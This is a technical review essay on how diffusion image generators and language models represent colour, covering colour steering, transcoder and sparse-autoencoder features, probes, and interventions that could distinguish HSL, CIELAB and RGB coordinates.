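ColorTuning scores much higher than the other method on web colours but slightly lower on the ISCC-NBS colours, for unclear reasons. On FLUX.2, it raised the score on web colours from 43% to 82% but left the ISCC-NBS score at 39%. In a laboratory study, 22 people with normal colour vision compared FLUX.1 pictures made with the two methods and strongly preferred ColorTuning's colours.

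The scoring may favour ColorTuning somewhat, because it corrects an object's average CIELAB colour inside an outline and the benchmark scores a very similar quantity. NumColor learned the colours of surfaces under realistic lighting, which can differ from the colours of the pixels.

### What successful steering says about the denoiser

Moving a finished code along a colour direction changes the decoded picture even if no denoiser runs afterwards. ColorTuning's success therefore requires only that the denoiser doesn't undo the shift. The paper describes a steering weight that falls to zero, which would give the denoiser time to respond, but its listed settings make the weight rise for both FLUX models. If the weight does rise, the strongest shifts come when the denoiser has the fewest steps left.

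Pach and colleagues' interventions are better evidence that the denoiser uses these directions, because a small displacement early in generation grew into a full colour change over the following 41 steps. The denoiser must have responded to the colour in the unfinished code.

These results still don't reveal which coordinates the denoiser uses. ColorTuning adds a displacement Um, where m holds the three amounts. For any invertible 3 × 3 matrix A,

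(UA)(A⁻¹m) = Um

Red, green and blue directions, or any other three directions that span the same space, could therefore replace the columns of U and give the same displacement. The small network would only have to learn different amounts. Its input isn't limited to one description of colour either, since it contains L*, a* and b* as well as chroma and the sine and cosine of the hue angle.

Steering works with both HSL and CIELAB, so success with one is not evidence for that colour space over the other. No direct comparison of the two seems to exist. Santamaria and colleagues compare ColorTuning with NumColor and with ColorWave, another colour-control method, while Pach and colleagues use their own PRECISE test. Even if both methods were tested on the same prompts, a difference in results might not be due to the colour space, because ColorTuning measures the current colour and uses a trained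 network, while the HSL method uses fixed formulas.

A better test would add small shifts of equal size in many directions of the colour subspace early in generation, and measure how much of each shift remains in the finished picture. If the denoiser handles brightness and two opponent contrasts separately, shifting one should have little effect on the other two. If it handles hue as a unit, the result should depend on the angle between the shift and the object's current hue.

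### Colour features inside the denoiser

The most direct evidence comes from *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026), which studies FLUX.1 [schnell], a version of FLUX.1 that needs only four denoising steps. The researchers trained wide networks called transcoders to imitate some of the denoiser's internal layers with only a few units active at a time. These units, called features, are often easier to interpret than the original neurons, and one can calculate how much each contributes to later features.

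The part of the denoiser that processes the image has features for individual colours. One is active on red regions of any object, so at this point the network has partly separated the colour from the object. Text features for the word "red", for related colours, and for objects that are usually red all contribute to this red feature.

The separate features for red, white and other colours look more like a set of categories than a colour space, but they are compatible with both, because the method tends to produce such lists. A feature's activation can't be negative, so an opponent axis from red to green would appear as two features, one for each end. A ring of hues would probably appear as several overlapping features. It would help to compare these features with the VAE's colour directions, or to test whether features for green suppress the red feature more than features for blue do. Nobody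 appears to have reported either comparison.

The study does explain one common error. When the prompt asks for a white stop sign, FLUX often draws a red one. The words "stop sign" activate text features associated with red, which raise the activity of the red image feature. Features for "white" lower that activity, but often not by enough. Mazur and colleagues tested this explanation by reversing and greatly amplifying the contribution of selected features, using eight prompts with unusual colours and 30 random starts for each.

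| Features changed | Requested colour appears | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 1% |
| Red image feature | 56% | 0% |
| Red image feature and three text features often active with it | 77% | 22% |
| Red image feature and three text features chosen by tracing | 82% | 14% |

The red feature and its sources in the text clearly affect colour. But the intervention multiplied their activity by −80, far outside the normal range, so it is weak evidence of how strongly they act in ordinary use. It also destroyed the strawberry in all 30 attempts to generate a blue one. Red is apparently part of how this denoiser represents a strawberry, which could not be predicted from any colour space.

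NumColor has the same difficulty with familiar objects. A request for green sunflowers still gives yellow ones. With FLUX.1, the pass rate at the coarsest level is 62% for clothing and accessories but 36% for fruit and vegetables. An accurate colour embedding therefore does not always override what the generator has learned about an object.

Across 20 image features, not only those for colour, the text's share of the traced contributions also fell quickly, from 90% at the first of the four steps to 5% at the last. This may be why ColorTuning can replace a colour late in generation, when the prompt has little effect. However, the tracing covers only 16 of the denoiser's 57 blocks, and the interpreted features account for less than half of the activity in the image features.

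An earlier paper, *One-Step is Enough* (Surkov, Wendler and colleagues, 2024), used sparse autoencoders, a related way of finding features, to study SDXL Turbo, a fast version of SDXL. It found that the network handles composition in earlier layers than material and style. This result doesn't show how the network arranges colours.

### Attaching colours to objects

A denoiser can also have well-ordered colours but put them on the wrong object. In *GenColorBench*, FLUX.1 scores 34% when a prompt names the colour of a single object, 19% when the model must keep that colour off the surroundings, and 10% when several objects have different colours. In *Color Bind*, Shomer-Chai, Peng and colleagues (2025) try to improve colour control by using penalties on attention and colour to adjust the latent code during generation. The success of such a method, like that of ColorTuning, would not show which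 colour coordinates the denoiser uses.

Santamaria and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Gomez-Villa and colleagues on colour illusions in diffusion models as support for expecting large networks to have colour structure like that of human vision. Such illusions could show a similarity to human vision without showing which colour axes the network uses, because RGB, HSL and CIELAB can all describe a shift in colour equally well. For example, people see the same grey patch as lighter on a dark background than on a light one. A denoiser with a similar effect would represent the patch differently on each background, even though the pixel values were the same.

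### Generators with other codes

The evidence for a simple colour subspace comes from autoencoders trained to reproduce pixels. Pach and colleagues, Arias and colleagues, and Santamaria and colleagues do not test StyleGAN, generators that work directly on pixels, or generators that use the features of a frozen image-recognition network, so their results don't show whether these generators have such a subspace. Each of the three cases would test a different part of the explanation.

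A pixel-space diffusion model has no VAE. Each position in its input holds red, green and blue values, so colour has exactly three dimensions there. Any opponent axes or hue variables inside the denoiser would have to come from its own training. Comparing such a model with a latent diffusion model trained on the same pictures would show how much the VAE's arrangement of colour affects how the denoiser represents it.

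StyleGAN has no VAE. It turns a random vector into a picture, using style values that act on whole layers instead of single positions. Researchers would therefore have to look for changes in the style values that alter an object's colour and little else, rather than start by encoding a uniform-colour image.

Representation autoencoders use the features of a frozen network such as DINOv2 as the latent code and train only a decoder to turn those features into pixels. DINOv2 was trained to give similar features to altered copies of the same picture, including copies with changed colours, so its training encouraged a simple representation of colour less than a VAE's does. If uniform colours still form a flat three-dimensional slice in its features, training for reconstruction cannot be the only cause of that arrangement.

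## What a mismatch would mean for interpreting learned representations

Interpretability researchers try to work out what the numbers inside a neural network represent, usually by matching them to quantities people already have names for. A network's representation of colour can fail to match a human colour space in three ways, ranging from harmless to serious. It can use different coordinates that convert to the human ones without loss, it can distort the distances between colours, or it can mix colour with other content or lose some of the colour information.

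### Different coordinates

If an encoder holds an exact affine copy of RGB, an analyst who knows the transformation can invert it and calculate hue, L* or any other coordinate of a human colour space. The mismatch therefore doesn't prevent the analyst from reading colours. But the analyst supplies the axis labels, and a statement such as "this direction is saturation" describes the analyst's calculation rather than anything the network does.

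Even a lossless conversion can cause two problems in later calculations that don't arise with red, green and blue values. First, hue is unstable near grey. A sideways error of 5% of the hue ring's radius changes the hue of a vivid colour by about 3°, but it can change the hue of a dull colour, a tenth of the radius from grey, by 30°. Second, ordinary averages can give the wrong hue. Two reds with hues of 350° and 10° average to 180°, which is cyan. The formula Pach and colleagues published for adjusting patches in HSL subtracts a plain average of the patches' HSL values. If their code does the same with hue, trying to turn these two red patches green (120°) would rotate both by −60° and make them roughly magenta.

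### Distorted distances

*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) defines a feature as a metric space, a set of values with a distance between any two of them. For hue, the values are angles and the distance is the shorter way round the circle. If values and codes correspond one to one and continuously, a circle of hues must give a closed loop of codes, but parts of that loop can still be greatly stretched or compressed relative to the distances between hues.

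For example, the years of the twentieth century lie along a curve in GPT-2 small, an early language model. They are in almost perfect order (rank correlation above 0.99) but unevenly spaced. The spacing fits the logarithm of the number of years before 2019, when GPT-2 came out. On that scale, a search for all years within a fixed distance of a given year might return ten years on either side of 1905 but only two on either side of 1995. Modell and colleagues tried the logarithm after an even scale had failed, so the unevenness is better established than the exact formula.

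They also embedded sentences containing English colour names with an OpenAI text model. The names formed a loop in the order of the colour wheel, although the match in distances was only "weakly plausible". They conclude that the model represents colour as a cycle of hues instead of in a space such as RGB. But the loop doesn't rule out RGB, because they had removed names for colours with low saturation or high brightness, and the colours left in an RGB cube after the same removal also surround its grey line.

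*The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) reports a clearer case of distortion. Hues form a closed loop inside models that process both images and text, but the hues that people call green bunch together. A clustering program would find a tight group of greens, and a steering step of fixed length would pass through more hues among the greens than elsewhere. Similarity fell steadily up to a hue difference of 90° and became erratic beyond that, so we can infer little from distances between very different hues.

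An analyst can sometimes correct for distortion. Suppose that all codes have length 1, and that the cosine similarity of two nearby codes u and v is a smooth function g(d²) of the distance d between their values, with g(0) = 1 and g falling as d grows. Then

|u − v| = √(2 − 2g(d²)) ≈ √(−2g′(0)) × d

Small steps in the code are therefore proportional to small steps in the feature. Modell and colleagues prove that adding up these steps along the curve recovers the feature's own distances, apart from the choice of unit. The length of a straight line between two distant codes need not give the right distance, because the line cuts across the curve. But the result requires the function g to be the same everywhere. A linear copy of RGB would not meet this requirement for visible colour differences, so researchers would have to measure the local scale for each region of colour.

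### Mixing and loss

If two colours have exactly the same code, no function of the code can tell them apart. When both are equally common, the guess with the smallest squared error is the colour halfway between them, which is wrong for both.

Mixing colour with other properties, such as pattern, does not necessarily remove colour information from the code. If a striped grey shirt and a plain orange one have the same colour coordinates at some position, the decoder can still distinguish them using the rest of the code or neighbouring positions. But a formula that converts only those three coordinates to HSL, CIELAB or RGB will give both shirts the same colour at that position.

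Matched inputs can show how serious the mixing is. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that language models arrange the days of the week in a ring. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, examined this ring in short excerpts of web text that end in the name of a day. The surrounding text scattered each day's codes by 0.65 times the ring's radius, not much less than the 0.90 between neighbouring days. They then made seven versions of each excerpt, one ending in each day, and subtracted the average code of the seven. This reduced the scatter to 0.23, so most of the mixing was a shift that all seven days shared.

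The same method would suit image generators. Researchers could render an object in many surface colours, encode the pictures and subtract the average encoding from each. If the remaining arrangement of colours is the same for a smooth vase and a woollen jumper, changing the object only shifts the encodings, and the same colour axes work for both once that shift is removed. If the arrangement rotates or shrinks with texture, the axes depend on the object.

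### What a successful probe shows

Suppose that a network turns a colour x into a code z = F(x) without losing anything, and that a researcher trains a probe, or small readout, to recover a human coordinate H(x) such as hue. Then

H(x) = H(F⁻¹(z))

so a probe flexible enough to learn this function will succeed whatever F is. It would also succeed on the values in an ordinary image file, which computes nothing at all.

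Even a linear probe can score well on an encoder that only copies RGB. For the 27 colours whose red, green and blue values are each 0, 0.5 or 1, the best linear probe of such an encoder would account for about 93% of the variance in CIELAB's L* and 83% of the variance in HSL lightness. A researcher who tried only one of these scales could therefore report a human lightness axis, whichever scale they chose.

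Language models offer an example of structure that a probe can read but a computation doesn't rely on. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B represents the months in a ring. But to answer "what month is six months after August?", the model adds 6 and 8 as ordinary numbers, gets 14 and converts this to February, rather than moving six months around the ring from August. Engels and colleagues, however, report that Mistral 7B and the related Llama 3 8B do use their circular representations to add days and months.

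When Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant part of the model's internal state from a months question into an ordinary sum, the model's answer matched the hidden total from the months question in over 60% of cases, counting answers exactly 100 too large. It never answered with a month. The hidden total was often right even when the model got the month wrong. The model combines the inputs at layer 18, but probes don't reliably find a ring for the answer until layers 22 to 25. Switching off 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of those in the layer's main processing block, cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%.

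The two studies may be compatible. The ring could store the month in the question, and the model could read the number 8 from it before adding. Changing the ring would then change the answer even though the model does not rotate anything. Similarly, a denoiser could read colour from a ring in the VAE's code and convert it into another representation in its first layer.

### Controls that would separate the colour spaces

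A probe's score is more informative when compared with the scores of alternatives, as in the proposed comparison between the eight-anchor mapping and plain interpolation. The alternatives should have equal numbers of adjustable parameters. A linear probe from FLUX.1's 16 channels to three coordinates has 51, whether it predicts RGB or CIELAB. An HSL probe would need a fourth output, because hue is represented by a sine and a cosine, so a fair comparison would have to allow for the extra parameters. Errors in different coordinates also have different units, so one should convert every prediction back to a colour and compare the errors in ΔE00. One could also predict the 16-channel code from the colour, which would give all the errors the same unit.

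The test colours should come from a region left out of the fitting, such as all the blues. A test colour picked at random usually has close neighbours among the training colours, so a flexible probe can succeed by interpolating between them. Extending the fit to a whole missing region is much harder.

Neither control shows what the network uses, which takes an intervention with different predicted outcomes. Feucht and colleagues ran their model on two prompts and replaced part of one internal state with the corresponding part of the other:

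h = h_o + R(Rᵀh_c − Rᵀh_o)

Here h_o is the state for the original prompt, h_c is the state for the other prompt, and the columns of R are perpendicular directions that span the part to replace. Training finds the R for which the answers change as the hypothesis predicts.

This could be done with colour in a denoiser by taking a generation that leads to a muted red vase, (0.75, 0.25, 0.25), and copying in only the hue of a yellow or blue one. The red vase has an L* of about 46. The rival coordinates predict different L* values after the change because each keeps a different kind of lightness constant.

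| Coordinates | Predicted L* with yellow hue | Predicted L* with blue hue |
|---|---|---|
| HSL | 75 | 35 |
| Mean of RGB and two perpendicular opponent axes | 60 | 35 |
| CIELAB | 46 | 46 |

Yellow separates all three systems, while blue separates only CIELAB from the other two. Each system would have its own R, with the same number of directions, and the test would use colours absent from the training.

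Interventions can also mislead, so they need a control for their strength. Gupta and colleagues tested whether positions between two weekdays stand for the time of day. They moved the model's representation of a day up to halfway towards its neighbour on the ring of weekdays and checked which hour the model then predicted in sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". The prediction changed by less than 0.02 hours. A step of equal length in a direction outside the ring, derived from early and late times, changed it by between one and two hours, while a random step had almost no effect. From the ring result alone, an analyst could have concluded that the model ignores small changes to this representation.

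Where the intervention is made also matters. In an earlier study, moving codes round the weekday ring near the end of the network changed the answers smoothly, which suggested a continuous variable. Gupta and colleagues reproduced this at layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B, but at layer 2 the answers barely changed near each day and then jumped between days. Near the output, a change in the code passes almost directly into the answer, so a smooth response there is weak evidence about what the network does earlier. Steering a picture's colour in the last few denoising steps has the same weakness.

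### Hue and the search for one direction per concept

Many interpretability methods assume that each concept has a single direction, and that internal states further along it represent more of the concept. Sparse autoencoders, for example, learn a long list of directions, or features, and describe each internal state as a sum of a few of them, with weights that can't be negative.

A single direction can't represent hue. On a ring of radius r, hue h lies at (r cos h, r sin h), so a direction can't distinguish two hues at equal angles on either side of it. For example, orange at 30° and pink at 330° are equally far along the red direction (0°).

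Suppose a sparse autoencoder has twelve features evenly spaced round a ring of radius r and may use only one at a time. Neighbouring features are 30° apart, so a hue can be up to 15° from the nearest. At 15°, the best weight is r cos 15°, which leaves a residual of r sin 15°, or 0.26 of the radius. The table shows how this changes with the number of features, assuming all hues are equally common.

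| Features on the ring | Largest hue error | Largest residual, as a share of the radius | Average variance missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 30° | 0.50 | 8.7% |
| 12 | 15° | 0.26 | 2.3% |
| 24 | 7.5° | 0.13 | 0.6% |

With twelve features, the autoencoder explains 97.7% of the variance, so the problem is not visible in its reconstruction score. A researcher would see twelve separate "colour features" and might not notice that they describe one two-dimensional variable. A larger autoencoder would split the features further, perhaps dividing red into scarlet and vermilion. Modell and colleagues conjecture that much of the splitting researchers observe in sparse autoencoders arises this way.

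If the autoencoder could use two features at once, three directions 120° apart would reproduce every hue exactly, but the pressure to use as few features as possible discourages this solution. For *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (a manifold is, loosely, a smooth curve or surface, such as a ring of hues), Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) trained five kinds of sparse autoencoder on Llama 3.1 8B and examined how they represented colours, days, years and other graded concepts. The autoencoders spread each concept over many partly redundant features, rather than using a small fixed group of features or dividing the concept cleanly into patches. Some features were active for years with the same last digit, and others for years in the same decade.

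Steering with one of these features can have odd results. On a hue ring of radius 1, adding one unit of red to blue gives magenta, and adding it to cyan gives grey. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this kind of geometry is one reason steering with single features is often unreliable.

They also tried to regroup features that belong together, using a model from physics:

p(s) ∝ exp( Σ J_ij s_i s_j + Σ h_i s_i )

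In this model, s_i is 1 if feature i is active and −1 if it isn't, h_i reflects how often it is active, and J_ij describes how features i and j affect each other. Twelve hue features that are active one at a time would have strongly negative J values between them. Comparing their directions would be less useful, because their cosine similarity is 0.87 for neighbours, 0 for hues 90° apart and −1 for opposites. In a small test with three features each for colours, days and temperature, J separated the groups clearly, but the similarity of directions did not. Bhalla and colleagues still regard regrouping as a workaround, because features that respond to several concepts make the pattern less clear. The method could still help show whether the separate red and white features in FLUX.1 [schnell] belong to a larger colour structure.

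Describing a representation as a list of separate features can be correct. Gupta and colleagues argue that the weekday ring consists of seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle. When a sentence could have referred to either of two days, its representation moved towards the centre of the ring and stayed close to the direction of one of them. But they aren't certain that low sensitivity marks the states a network uses, and the weekday names among the model's possible outputs account for much of the pattern. Weekdays are also discrete, and Gupta and colleagues leave continuous concepts such as colour to future work.

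In a VAE, the codes between those for named hues are clearly meaningful, because the encoder produces a code for every intermediate colour and the decoder turns that code back into the colour. A denoiser could still be biased towards a few colours. To test this, one could rotate its internal code for an object's hue in equal steps, early in the network, and see whether the colour in the picture changes evenly or jumps from one named colour to the next.

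### How far the lessons from colour extend

The work on colour is encouraging for interpretability researchers. Pach and colleagues started with a variable that people already understood, found where FLUX.1 stores it, read it from unfinished pictures and changed it, all without training anything. In the ICML version of their paper, the object-only method came closer to the target colours than five other colour-control methods. Santamaria and colleagues used their own colour directions to reduce a picture's saturation in steps and to copy the palette of a reference image, but they show only examples.

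This success depended on inputs that differ only in colour. Researchers can produce similar inputs for weekdays, clock times or temperatures by changing one word in a fixed sentence. Isolating honesty or politeness is much harder, because an honest and a dishonest answer usually also differ in content and wording. A direction that separates the two kinds of answer could represent any of these differences. The optimistic lesson therefore extends most safely to concepts that researchers can vary without changing anything else.

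Colour also gives a reason for caution, because researchers disagree about the labels even with known inputs and published formulas. Most concepts lack such a reference, so the first plausible label could stand without anyone noticing that others fit equally well. For example, Bhalla and colleagues used their grouping method to find a structure in Llama 3.1 8B that they describe as uncertainty in scientific contexts. The description is reasonable, but no standard scale of uncertainty exists to check it against. Similarly, Modell and colleagues acknowledge that their tests need an initial guess at the distances between a concept's values, that this guess would be hard to make for emotions, and that a model may use distances that match no existing human understanding.

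However, choosing between labels may be harder for colour than for many other concepts. HSL, CIELAB and RGB all describe the same three numbers, so each can account for every colour, and no test colour can favour one over another. Researchers therefore have to compare them using distances, straight lines and interventions. For other concepts, rival labels often apply to different inputs. If Llama's structure might represent either uncertainty or merely the vocabulary of measurement, a researcher can write some sentences that express doubt without technical terms and others that report an exact measurement with complete confidence. The model's response to those sentences would be evidence for one label over the other.
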